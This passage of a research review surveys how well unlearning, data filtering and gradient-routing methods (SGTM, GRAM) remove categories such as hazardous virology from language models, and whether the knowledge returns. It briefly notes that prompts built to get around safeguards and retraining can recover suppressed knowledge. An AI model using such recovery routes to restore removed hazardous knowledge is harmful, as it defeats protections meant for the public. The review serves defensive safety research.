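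The failures are just as hard to interpret, because training a model to avoid an algorithm might also stop it from using that algorithm even if it could work it out again. When asked to reinvent Prim's algorithm, the model never succeeded without a hint, although it still had Dijkstra's, which has almost the same structure. Zhao and colleagues tried to limit this problem by keeping programming tasks out of the unlearning data, and the success of the hints suggests that the models could still write the code. But in another experiment they left the weights unchanged and only prevented the models from writing an algorithm's name. Average success still fell by 23 percentage points, so a model can evidently fail to produce an algorithm that is entirely in its weights.

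To find out which algorithms a model can really reinvent, researchers would have to train one on data that never mentions them. Zhao and colleagues considered this and judged it too expensive.

### Missing information and missing computation

A model can work out the algorithms again by reasoning, but it needs outside information to recover an isolated fact. If a stranger was equally likely to have been born in any year of a century, identifying the year takes about 6.6 bits of information, which reasoning cannot supply. This is why Deeb and Roger's control model did little better than chance on the invented birth years.

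When the knowledge is an algorithm, the problem determines which programs are acceptable. Someone with unlimited time could test every possible program in order of length until they found a fast solution. This would take a great deal of computation but no further information, so a hint helps by shortening the search. In the formula above, $H(Y\mid P)$ is zero, but a small model may still never find the answer.

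A good enough learner may therefore work out principles and methods again, but someone has to teach it isolated facts again. We would also expect this from natural latents, since many different observations reveal the same principle. Hazardous virology contains both kinds of knowledge. A capable model might work out in general terms why a procedure is necessary, but it would have to look up or measure the temperature at which a particular step works.

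O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar division to explain why filtering seems to work for scientific knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small proportion of documents, whereas a model doesn't need precise knowledge to produce toxic text.

Independence, the fourth sense in which a model might follow a human boundary, therefore depends partly on how well the model reasons. A category could be independent for one model but not for another that knows the same facts and reasons better. The same model might also work out the removed knowledge when given more time to think. So as models become more capable, a removal that once worked may stop working, and developers would have to delete more ordinary knowledge to prevent this.

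Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, which seems to point the other way. However, they compared each filtered model with unfiltered training, and larger models learn more medicine from unfiltered text, so the gap can widen even if the filtered models also improve. Their models were also too small to do much reasoning. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering, and whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data. Researchers could investigate this by training filtered models of several sizes and testing them separately on isolated facts and on principles. If removal weakens because larger models can infer the missing knowledge, scores on the principles should rise with size, while scores on the facts should stay close to chance.

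## Where knowledge of a category is stored

If researchers could find the weights that still hold knowledge after unlearning, they might be able to remove it directly instead of training the model to stop expressing it.

To delete one category of knowledge from a model without damaging others, researchers would need to know which parameters carry it and what else those parameters carry. A model could store all its knowledge of baking in 1% of its weights but use the same weights for brewing. That knowledge would be in one small part of the model, but it wouldn't be separate from brewing in the way people separate the two. Or the model could spread its knowledge of baking through every layer, in weights that did nothing else. Deleting those weights would remove baking and leave brewing alone, even though baking wasn't stored in any one place.

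### Two-layer networks with readable weights

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied networks simple enough that people could tell from the weights what each network had learned. Each network received a list of true-or-false variables and had to report whether they satisfied any of several clauses, each of which stands in for a concept. One example had 16 variables and four clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true".

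After training, the clauses are visible in the first layer. Some neurons have large positive weights on the variables of one clause, or sometimes several, and raise the output when those variables are all true. Other neurons cancel false positives from variables that don't complete any clause.

Kodama and colleagues then made the networks unlearn a clause in three ways, tuning each method so that the network stopped recognising that clause but still recognised the others. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method hardly changed the weights and had only inhibited the clause. The average cosine distance between the old and new weights was at most 0.017, on a scale where 0 means the vectors point the same way and 1 means they are at right angles. The third method, distillation, trained a new network from random weights to imitate the old one on data without the clause.

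The table shows how many rounds of retraining a typical network needed to recognise 80% of the examples of the forgotten clause. Retraining stopped after 60 rounds.

| Method | Retrained on the forgotten clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on the other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37, in the 46% of runs that succeeded |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14, in the 83% of runs that succeeded |
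| Distillation | 17 | Never | Never |

In these networks the clauses had no variables in common. When clauses shared variables, retraining on the other clauses restored the forgotten one even more often, in 83% of runs after gradient ascent and in every run after the task-vector method. This retraining mostly reversed the unlearning. In the weights that encoded the forgotten clause, on average at least 98% of the length of retraining's change lay along the line that unlearning had followed. With so few weights, a random change would average only about 30% to 40%.

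The distilled networks' slower recovery is better evidence that the clause was gone than their cosine distance of about 1 from the originals. Two networks that start from different random weights will usually differ this much even if both learn the same clauses.

The networks are tiny, and the clauses are much neater than any human category. But the weights encode the intended concepts very clearly, and two standard unlearning methods still failed to remove one of them. Unlearning can therefore fail even when a network's concepts match ours.

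### Traces of concepts in language models

Much of a language model's factual knowledge seems to sit in its MLP layers, which alternate with the layers that move information between words. The output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum,

$$\sum_i m_i v_i,$$

where each $v_i$ is a fixed vector of parameters and the number $m_i$ depends on the text. Researchers can work out which tokens a vector $v_i$ makes more likely, and sometimes these tokens clearly belong together.

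In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched two models, each with about 350,000 such vectors, for vectors that matched a concrete concept. The tokens for one vector included "Harry", "Hog" and "wand". They kept a vector only if adding random noise to it changed the model's answers about the matching concept much more than answers about other concepts. This left 285 vectors, all formed during ordinary training.

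Existing unlearning methods that use fine-tuning, such as gradient ascent, greatly changed what the models said about a concept but barely changed the concept's vector, which kept a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the original. Damaging that one vector had a more selective effect. On a scale where 1 means that the model gives the same answers as before, answers about the concept fell to 0.53 in one model and 0.33 in the other, while answers about other concepts fell only to 0.95 and 0.79.

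So some concepts are stored partly in one place in an ordinary network. Other parameters must store the rest, since damaging the vector left many answers partly intact. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a vector may also encode something besides its concept. They also acknowledge that they deliberately chose concepts whose vectors were easy to identify, so we can't infer from their results how common such concepts are.

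Hong and colleagues found that prompts designed to get around safeguards usually made a concept's vector more active, even after unlearning. But when the prompt used a less common language, the vector became less active than it was for an ordinary English question. They suggest that the model may use partly different vectors for the same subject in other languages. If so, the vector for Harry Potter is closer to a vector for Harry Potter in English than to one for Harry Potter in general, which is a boundary people wouldn't draw.

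### Does finding the location help?

Several unlearning methods first estimate where the target knowledge is, then change only those parameters. Researchers disagree about whether this works.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of choosing which parts of a model to change. Output tracing picks the components that most affect the model's final answer, while the alternative targets an earlier step, fact lookup. When a model processes an athlete's name, certain MLP layers add the athlete's sport to the name's representation, and later components turn this into an answer. To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's representations and looked for where accuracy rose fastest.

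They then fine-tuned the chosen components of three models to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, keeping the number of trainable parameters the same for both approaches. When they switched to multiple-choice questions, models with edited lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. Retraining on the true sports of half the athletes restored about 20% of the forgotten information about the other half in models with edited lookup layers, compared with up to 63% in models whose edits were chosen by output tracing. After edits chosen by output tracing, a classifier could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers.

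Targeting fact lookup had a much smaller advantage when Guo and colleagues edited facts about every player of one sport, which is closer to removing a human category. Retraining could not test those edits, because a model retrained on the fact that half the players play basketball can reasonably predict the same for the rest. The best evidence for targeting fact lookup therefore comes from edits to arbitrary sets of facts.

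Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, avoided having to find the location by choosing it themselves:

1. They trained a model on 3,600 questions and answers about invented authors, letting all its parameters change.
2. They picked a random 10% of the vectors in its MLP layers and taught it another 400 answers by changing only those vectors.
3. They made it unlearn the 400 answers by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

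The study scored the trade-off between forgetting and retention throughout unlearning. Knowing the right location gave no reliable advantage. With NPO on Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the average score was 0.619 for the right vectors and 0.625 for the wrong ones. None of the differences across four unlearning methods and two models was statistically significant. Three existing methods for finding the location all did worse than choosing vectors at random.

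An unlearning method can suppress an answer as well by changing parameters that don't store it as by changing the ones that do. Suppose the score for an answer is the sum of two weights, and learning the answer raised the first weight from 0 to 3. The method could return the first weight to 0, or it could leave it alone and lower the second from 0 to −3. Both changes bring the score to 0, but the second change leaves the answer stored in the first weight, so anything that restores the second weight will bring the answer back.

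Lee and colleagues judged success by the model's outputs and did not try to recover the answers by retraining, so their test can't distinguish these two cases. Their results therefore conflict less with those of Guo and colleagues than they appear to. Changes in many different places can evidently stop a model from expressing knowledge, but the place may still affect how easily the knowledge returns. The two studies also agree about many existing localisation methods, since Guo and colleagues found that output tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

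### Known locations and recovery

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) combined a known storage location with a recovery test. They continued pretraining two models, with one and seven billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Ordinary text could change all the weights.

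After unlearning three of the groups, they checked whether each method had altered the right weights. They measured the probability that a random weight from the right set shows more sign of targeted change than a random weight outside it, so chance would give 0.5. Three existing methods scored between 0.50 and 0.52. One of them, SimNPO, nevertheless suppressed email addresses in the smaller model almost as well as an "oracle" method that was given the weights to change.

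They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and repeatedly asked for the forgotten ones. The oracle's models leaked the fewest email addresses, which supports the idea that suppression is easier to undo when it changes the wrong weights. But SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle for phone and driving-licence numbers, and another imprecise method leaked no phone numbers from the larger model. The oracle also used a different loss from the other methods, so location may not explain all of its advantage. To isolate the effect of location, someone could run the oracle's loss on an equally large set of wrong weights, as Lee and colleagues did, and then try to recover the details.

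Boglioni and colleagues planted the details in weights they had assigned. In preliminary tests, the models memorised the details about equally well whether those weights formed whole neurons and attention heads or were scattered at random. The number of weights did matter, since 5% was enough and 2% was not. The email addresses to forget and those to keep were stored in different weights only because the researchers had put them there, so the separation is not evidence that the models had two concepts of an email address. Boglioni and colleagues caution that storage in ordinary models may not be very localised, and suggest confining sensitive material to chosen parameters during training.

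### Separating parameters into features

Even a single MLP vector may contribute to several concepts, so deleting it can remove too much. A method called PISCES edits part of the vector instead. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a vector as a combination of features from a much larger set:

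$$v \approx \sum_f m_f w_f.$$

Here $w_f$ is the direction of feature $f$ and $m_f$ is its strength in $v$. They select features whose associated words match the concept, check them by hand, and find the MLP vectors in which those features are strongest. They then make those features' strengths negative and rebuild the vectors, leaving the other features unchanged.

The table compares PISCES with RMU and MEMIT, a method for editing individual facts. It shows accuracy as a percentage of the original model's, averaged over eleven concepts such as Harry Potter, golf and uranium. The last column gives accuracy on the concept after retraining on text about it with the answers removed.

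| Model | Method | Target concept | Similar subjects | Target after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MEMIT | 16% | 38% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 22% | 77% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-2B | PISCES | 14% | 84% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MEMIT | 25% | 59% | 101% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 8% | 87% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISCES | 8% | 88% | 65% |

PISCES combined selectivity with resistance to retraining better than the other methods. It suppressed the concept only slightly better than they did, and *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) likewise found it comparable to RMU on open-ended questions about eight concepts. There was no control model that had never learned the concepts, so some of the accuracy after retraining may come from new learning.

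Success also varied between concepts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues rated whether each selected feature matched the target concept or something else, such as sport in general instead of baseball. The better the match, the fewer questions about the concept the model could still answer (correlation −0.72). Golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland had precise features, but uranium did not.

This is better evidence about boundaries than an overall failure rate, because the model and the method were the same for every concept. It suggests that some human categories match the model's features more closely than others. However, the features also depend on the autoencoder, and a different autoencoder might have had one for uranium. If autoencoders of several sizes all had a feature for golf and none had one for uranium, the difference would more likely come from the model.

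### Capabilities in a few attention heads

Skills may have a more compact location than facts do. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for them in attention heads, the components that move information between words. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and testing them one at a time is slow. They instead switched off small random groups of heads and modelled the accuracy in trial $i$ as

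$$y_i \approx \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}x_j,$$

where $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if head $j$ was off and 0 otherwise, and $x_j$ is the effect of losing that head. If only a few heads matter, a regression that favours solutions with few non-zero effects can find them from 100 or 200 trials.

Switching off the top five heads for mathematics lowered the model's accuracy on school maths problems by about 41 percentage points, but lowered its average score on general tests by only one point. Switching off heads chosen using those problems also lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60 points. Bair and colleagues found similar, though often weaker, effects for writing code, swearing and rhyming across six models.

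A model that kept only these heads and lost most of the others performed poorly, so these heads don't contain the skills by themselves. Losing two heads caused most of the drop in mathematics performance, and earlier research had found that one tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. These two seem to carry out an operation that arithmetic requires, much as single transistors did for particular games in the chip experiment.

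The method found no such heads for hazardous knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off the best five candidates lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions by less than one point in biology and by about three in chemistry and cybersecurity. In two smaller Llama models, however, switching off a single head reduced accuracy on WMDP almost to guessing while leaving most general abilities intact. Accuracy also collapsed on MMLU, which covers mostly harmless subjects in the same format, so the effect was not specific to hazardous knowledge. Bair and colleagues conclude that the head helps to answer multiple-choice questions that test knowledge.

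### Scattered storage and shared concepts

Scattered storage is evidence only against the claim that knowledge of a category is stored in one place. Thousands of weights in many layers can still help compute one clean direction for the category. Compact storage is also weak evidence that the model shares the human concept, as the multiple-choice head shows.

Checking what other knowledge the same weights hold could be more informative. Suppose the weights that hold a model's knowledge of bread also held much more of its knowledge of beer than of cake. That would suggest that the model groups bread with beer. If they held just as much of its knowledge of cricket and tax law, the sharing would suggest only that the model had too few weights to give each subject its own. Even the overlap between bread and beer might reflect only shared facts about yeast.

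## Training a model so that a category can be removed

Searching a finished model for the weights that hold virology may fail because ordinary training didn't confine that knowledge to one set of weights. Developers can avoid the search by choosing before training which weights will learn about virology, then deleting those weights afterwards. A model trained this way can show whether a network is able to hold a human category in a removable part, and how much performance is lost by doing so, but it can't show where an ordinary model keeps its knowledge.

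### Choosing which weights learn from which text

Each step of training has a forward pass, in which the network computes a prediction, and a backward pass, in which the training algorithm works out how changing each weight would affect the error. Normally every weight then moves a little. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, left the forward pass alone but let each example change only some of the weights. In its simplest form, the update that an example $x$ makes to a weight $\theta_j$ is

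$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_j},$$

where $L(x)$ is the error and $\eta$ is the step size. The mask $m_j(x)$ is 1 if the example may change that weight and 0 if it may not. (Cloud and colleagues actually masked the signals that pass back through chosen neurons, which also alters the updates to earlier layers. Later researchers masked the weights directly, as in the formula.)

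In one experiment they tried to remove stories that mention forests, trees or woodland from a small model of children's stories:

1. Expand: add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Route: train the model from scratch. On chosen words in forest stories, let the new neurons learn normally, and make the original neurons in those layers learn more slowly, not at all, or even in reverse.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then train briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

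Adding and deleting neurons without routing had almost no effect, so routing must have stored something in them. When every forest story had a label, a model trained on filtered data resisted retraining best. When some labels were missing, both methods treated the unlabelled forest stories as ordinary ones, and routing removed more than filtering did. But routing also made the model worse at ordinary stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

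Cloud and colleagues used only 20 tokens, including "virus", "vaccine" and "DNA", as labels when training a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the set-aside neurons raised the model's error by 1.94 on ordinary web text and by 1.69 on biology papers from WMDP, so the rest of the network depended on those neurons for much more than virology. After they repaired the model with a little web text and retrained it on two of the biology papers, its error was still 0.18 above the original model's on biology, but only 0.03 above it on web text. The biology figure hardly changed when they excluded the 20 tokens, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

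### Selective gradient masking

In December 2025, *Beyond Data Filtering* introduced a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. It sets aside one of the 32 attention heads in every layer and 64 of the few thousand MLP neurons. What happens next depends on the label of each example:

| Example | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target | Whole network | Only the set-aside weights |
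| Labelled as something else | Set-aside weights switched off | Only the other weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All weights |

After training, the developers zero the set-aside weights. Switching these weights off during training for the examples in the second row trains the rest of the network to work without them, so deleting them should do less damage.

The most realistic test used a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the category to remove. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, and biology made up 3.7% of the text. For comparison, the researchers trained one model without the biology articles and another that also lacked articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. After deletion, the SGTM model predicted biology text worse than either comparison model.

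The researchers then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. The SGTM model needed 350 steps, and the filtered models needed 325 and 350. An ordinary model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed only 50. SGTM therefore removed about as much as filtering did, and may not have removed more even though its error on biology started higher. Compared with a filtered model that was equally good at general text, the SGTM model recovered faster at first and then at about the same rate. They take this as a sign that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

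### Several modules in one model

In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, described a method for several categories at once. A company could then give a vetted laboratory a model that knows virology and give everyone else the same model without it. They call the method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer keeps its usual MLP, the core, and gains a small extra MLP for each category $i$:

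$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. The rules for training are as follows:

- On general text, the core is active and learns. Some of the time a randomly chosen module is also active and learns, which makes the core work well whether modules are on or off.
- On text from a labelled category, the core and that category's module are both active. The module always learns, but the rest of the network learns only some of the time.
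- On unlabelled text, every module is active and every weight learns.

After training, the developer deletes whichever modules a user shouldn't have.

Roland and colleagues measure a model's performance by how far through training an ordinary model was when it reached the same error. A ratio of 0.6 means the model does as well as the ordinary one did 60% of the way through. In an experiment with children's stories on 48 topics, they gave four topics their own modules. The average ratio for a topic was 0.95 with its module on and 0.77 with it off. Models trained on filtered data scored 0.96 and 0.78. The ratio for a removed topic is still high because predicting any story mostly requires knowing ordinary English. One test story began with a boy hearing a strange whirring sound outside. The model continued with a small glowing alien when its "Alien Encounters" module was on, and with tiny robots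 working in the fields when it was off.

They then trained models on web text, code and scientific papers, and on four specialised domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. At 800 million parameters, a single GRAM model could closely match any of five separately filtered models, depending on which module was on. It also resisted retraining about as well as they did, while an unlearning method applied after training mostly did not. The match with filtering held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the researchers trained the two largest sizes only once. The ratio for removed domains fell as the models grew, but Roland and colleagues add in a blog post about the method that the larger models were still better at those domains in absolute terms.

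Nobody has shown that this works in a commercial model. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

### What a separate category costs

These experiments show that ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce removable categories, even in a network that could hold them. Subjects that are hard to unlearn from a finished model are much easier to remove if the training algorithm keeps them separate from the start. Failed unlearning is therefore poor evidence that a network can't store biology or virology separately.

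After deletion, the SGTM model's general knowledge was modestly weaker than an ordinary model's, matching that of one trained with 5% less computation. On the subjects closest to biology, such as medicine, it matched a model trained with 38% less. On those same subjects, filtering only the biology articles out of the training data had the same effect as using 7% less computation, and filtering out the articles on those subjects as well had the same effect as using 67% less.

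However, SGTM's main configuration also hindered learning biology. Before deletion, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computation. Much of the biology was missing because the model had never learned it, so this is weak evidence that a network can hold a subject and then lose it cleanly. A looser configuration, with more set-aside neurons and some weights that all text could change, is stronger evidence. Before deletion, it was as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 30% less computation. After deletion, that figure rose to 88%, with hardly any harm to other subjects. With filtering, it was 95%.

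GRAM has a similar trade-off, which depends on how often text from a category can change the rest of the network. In the experiments with stories, the ratios were 0.90 for general text and 0.69 for removed topics when such changes were never allowed, and 0.97 and 0.89 when they were always allowed. The main experiments with virology and the other domains allowed them half the time.

None of this shows that the network would have grouped the material as people do. When every example has a label, the researchers decide where the network learns it, and the category could be almost anything. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) gives each repeated document its own set of neurons, which are active only when the model trains on that document. All documents share the remaining neurons. In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the documents' own neurons removed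 over half of the advantage the models had gained by memorising those documents, and performance on new text was as good as after standard training. Being removable is not a sign that something is a concept if a network can hold a removable unit for a single children's story.

### Where the network learns unlabelled examples

The results with missing labels are more informative, because nobody decides where the network should learn those examples. In another SGTM experiment, researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to be removed. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled and mixed it with English. After deleting the set-aside weights, they measured how well the model still predicted Spanish and estimated how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to train on to do equally well. They define leakage as that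 amount divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish.

When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. The knowledge of Spanish that remained after deletion was equivalent to training on about 965,000 tokens, so leakage, the ratio of the two, was 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models. Filtering would have a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns from every Spanish story the filter misses.

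These figures may be too low. Deleting weights can make the probabilities of relevant words unrealistically small, which exaggerates how much the model has lost. The researchers corrected for this in their main comparisons by making a small adjustment after deletion, but not when measuring leakage.

Roland and colleagues found a similar effect when they hid half the labels from a GRAM model with 400 million parameters. The ratio for the removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and filtering 0.99.

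Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. In their explanation, labelled examples create useful features in the set-aside part of the network. Those features also help to predict similar unlabelled examples, which leaves less error to drive the same learning in the rest of the network.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Suppose that predicting Spanish well requires the two weights to add up to 1, and both start at 0. One is in the set-aside part and the other is in the rest of the network. Every Spanish example raises the first weight, but only the unlabelled examples, a proportion $u$ of the total, also raise the second. If the examples arrive in random order, the weights grow in the ratio $1:u$ until they add up to 1, so the second weight ends at about

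$$w_{\text{rest}} = \frac{u}{1+u}.$$

With 20% of the examples unlabelled, this is about 0.17. If a developer instead filters out the labelled examples, the model can fit the unlabelled ones only through the second weight, which reaches 1 with enough training.

Absorption therefore requires the set-aside part to be active when the network reads unlabelled text. In an older design called DEMix, each text passes through only one module per layer. An unlabelled forest story goes through the ordinary module, so the forest module can't reduce the error on that story. Cloud and colleagues found no absorption in DEMix.

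*Beyond Data Filtering* looked for more direct evidence by measuring which weights new text would change in the trained model if there were no masks. Relative to their size, the set-aside weights would change much more in response to Spanish than to English. But in the rest of the network, the two languages would cause changes of similar size, so these measurements don't fully explain why leakage was so low. Roland and colleagues think absorption explains their own result, but they haven't tested this directly.

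### What absorption shows about boundaries

The training algorithm had no labels identifying the remaining stories as Spanish, but the network grouped them with the labelled ones because features learned from one group also helped with the other. To that extent, the network itself learned to group the examples as people would, which is better evidence of a shared boundary than a clean removal with complete labels.

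But the researchers still created the part of the network that absorbed the examples. Without routing, the features for virology might have been scattered among those for medicine and chemistry. Absorption shows that virology papers are similar enough for a network to learn them together when something groups them, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network does so.

The categories were also easy to tell apart. A network could separate Spanish from English by vocabulary alone and recognise Lisp by its many parentheses. Roland and colleagues included general papers from arXiv, an online archive, so that their modules wouldn't specialise in the format of scientific papers, but the virology papers came from a different archive, so differences in style might still have helped the network distinguish them. None of these categories has a boundary as disputed as that of hazardous virology.

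Which examples lack labels also matters. In the Spanish and GRAM experiments, labels were missing at random, so almost every unlabelled example closely resembled some labelled ones. Real classifiers tend to miss unusual cases, such as a dangerous method in a paper about vaccines. The set-aside part would have learned less that applies to such a paper, so absorption should be weaker. Roland and colleagues list such errors as a question for future research. The Wikipedia experiment is closer to real conditions, since biology also appears in articles that the classifier assigned to other topics, but nobody knows exactly which passages those were.

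A better test of the boundary is to label only a narrow part of a category and see what else the model groups with it. Cloud and colleagues did something like this with the word "California" in a model with 303 million parameters. They routed the updates for predicting that word to a single coordinate of the representation in the middle and later layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that coordinate were variants of "California", followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Arizona, and then Sacramento, the capital of California.

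They reasonably take this as evidence that routing one word captures a broader concept. But the coordinate seems to represent something more like "names of American states" than California itself, perhaps because these names appear in similar sentences. A person asked what belongs with California would surely name Sacramento before Oregon. By the earlier test, spill to the neighbours was at least as great as reach within the category. This is only one word and one measure of similarity, but it suggests that an absorbed group can have a sensible boundary that differs from the one the label was meant to mark.

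### A category with nothing in common

Researchers could test whether absorption depends on a category's coherence by repeating these experiments with an arbitrary category of unrelated examples. The papers on gradient routing, SGTM and GRAM don't report such a control with some of the labels missing. Roland and colleagues chose their story topics arbitrarily, taking the first four in alphabetical order, but each topic was coherent.

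Cloud and colleagues came closer by dividing handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9, a boundary that has little to do with their shapes. They trained a network to compress each image into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it, routing 0–4 to one half of the numbers and 5–9 to the other. A separate decoder, given only the second half, reconstructed images with an error of 0.08 for 5–9 and 0.32 for 0–4. The network could therefore keep the two groups apart, a separation that Cloud and colleagues call "unnatural". Most other ways of dividing the digits gave similar figures. But the separation also needed a strong penalty on large values among the 32 numbers. Without routing or the penalty, a network trained only on 5–9 could encode 0–4 equally well, because both groups consist of the same kinds of stroke.

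They also split 100 kinds of object, such as otters and castles, in half by class number, which follows alphabetical order. Routing again separated the halves, but the network became significantly less accurate at recognising objects. Every image in both experiments had a label, so neither can show whether unlabelled members of an arbitrary category would be grouped with the labelled ones.

Ghosal and colleagues tried routing with a random sample of stories that had nothing in common except that the model saw them many times. The set-aside neurons learned only from these stories, and the other neurons only from the rest. The network learned more slowly than usual, and deleting the set-aside neurons hurt its performance on new stories more as training went on. This may mean that arbitrary categories are hard to separate without harming the network, though repetition encourages memorisation,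 which could explain part of the result. The masks also affected only the backward pass, so, unlike in SGTM, the other neurons never operated without the set-aside ones during training.

Unlabelled examples can end up in a removable part of a network even when they have no subject in common. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) tried to undo the effects of corrupted training images after identifying only some of them, in some cases as few as a tenth. Their method adds new neurons to a finished network, directs the corrupted examples there during further training, and then discards or deactivates those neurons. It performed well both on corrupted images that shared a visual pattern and on random images with random wrong labels. The mislabelled images have in common that their labels conflict with what the network learns from the other images. A network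 might similarly group unlabelled texts because they are rare or hard to predict, rather than because of their subject.

A patchwork category, such as botany, chess and naval battles combined, would be a better control for absorption than a fully random set of articles. The random set would be a useful baseline, but its result is predictable. Its unlabelled members are no different from other articles, so nothing would lead the network to learn them in the set-aside part. With the patchwork category, researchers could label half of the articles at random and compare the leakage with that of biology. If the leakage were equally low, absorption with randomly missing labels would show only that the network learns similar articles in the same part. Equally low leakage seems likely, since the network could learn unlabelled chess articles with labelled ones whether or not the category also included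 botany.

Researchers could then label only one part of each category, such as botany within biology. If the model groups biology as people do, the part of the network set aside for botany should also hold much of what the model knows about zoology, but little of what it knows about chess or about a subject outside biology that is as similar to botany as zoology is. If botany and zoology share much of their knowledge, it should also be harder to put them in different parts of the network than to separate botany from chess.

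## Damage to neighbouring knowledge

Unlearning usually harms some knowledge it was meant to keep, and the harm tends to be worst for knowledge close to the target. The common explanation is entanglement, meaning that the model uses the same representations or parameters for what it should forget and what it should keep. If that is right, the damage might reveal which things the model groups together. But a crude method would also harm neighbouring knowledge, and sometimes what was counted as neighbouring knowledge was actually part of the target.

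### Measuring entanglement

To look for sharing in the parameters, researchers can take the dot product of two gradients, as in the calculation of whether forgetting spreads from one set of facts to another. To look for it in the representations, they can compute one vector for each biology article and one for each other article, then ask how far the two clouds of points overlap. Three measures of this are common:

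- The variance entanglement score compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between their centres. Two clouds one unit apart are entangled if each is five units wide, but not if each is a tenth of a unit wide.
- Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of many smooth functions over the two clouds, so it can detect a difference in shape even when the centres coincide.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto random lines and calculates how far the points of one would have to move to match the other.

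### Six models with different degrees of separation

Most studies of entanglement compare different forget sets or methods in the same model, so the subject matter could explain the results. Wybitul and colleagues varied the model instead. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. SGTM confines labelled biology to a set-aside part of the network. They never deleted the set-aside weights or gave the unlearning methods any information about them. On all three measures, biology became more separate from other subjects as the share of SGTM grew, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

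They then unlearned biology in every model with the same texts and the same three methods, and compared the models once each one's error on biology had risen by 0.4. The table compares the damage to the most separated models with the damage to the model trained without SGTM. The adjacent subjects were medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

| Method | Damage to unrelated subjects | Damage to adjacent subjects |
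|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times less | About 4 times less |
| RMU | About 4 times less | No clear difference |
| Pushing the weights away from their original values | About 1.3 times less, with overlapping error bars | Slightly less, with overlapping error bars |

The real-world relation between biology and medicine was the same for every model, so it can't explain the differences between models. With gradient ascent, training the model differently could have avoided about three quarters of the damage in the ordinary model.

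Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may have altered properties of the models other than entanglement. At least two such changes seem likely. SGTM concentrates biology knowledge in a few weights, so where that knowledge is stored might matter as well as how much it overlaps with other knowledge. SGTM with the same settings also made an earlier model much worse at biology before any deletion, so the most separated models here probably had less biology knowledge to remove. Someone could check this by applying the same unlearning to an ordinary model trained on fewer biology articles.

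Even if entanglement is the whole explanation, the ordinary model could still sort articles exactly as people do.

### A theorem about overlap

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that entanglement makes some damage unavoidable with any method. They study Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in 50 steps, guided by the user's text prompt. Their argument runs as follows:

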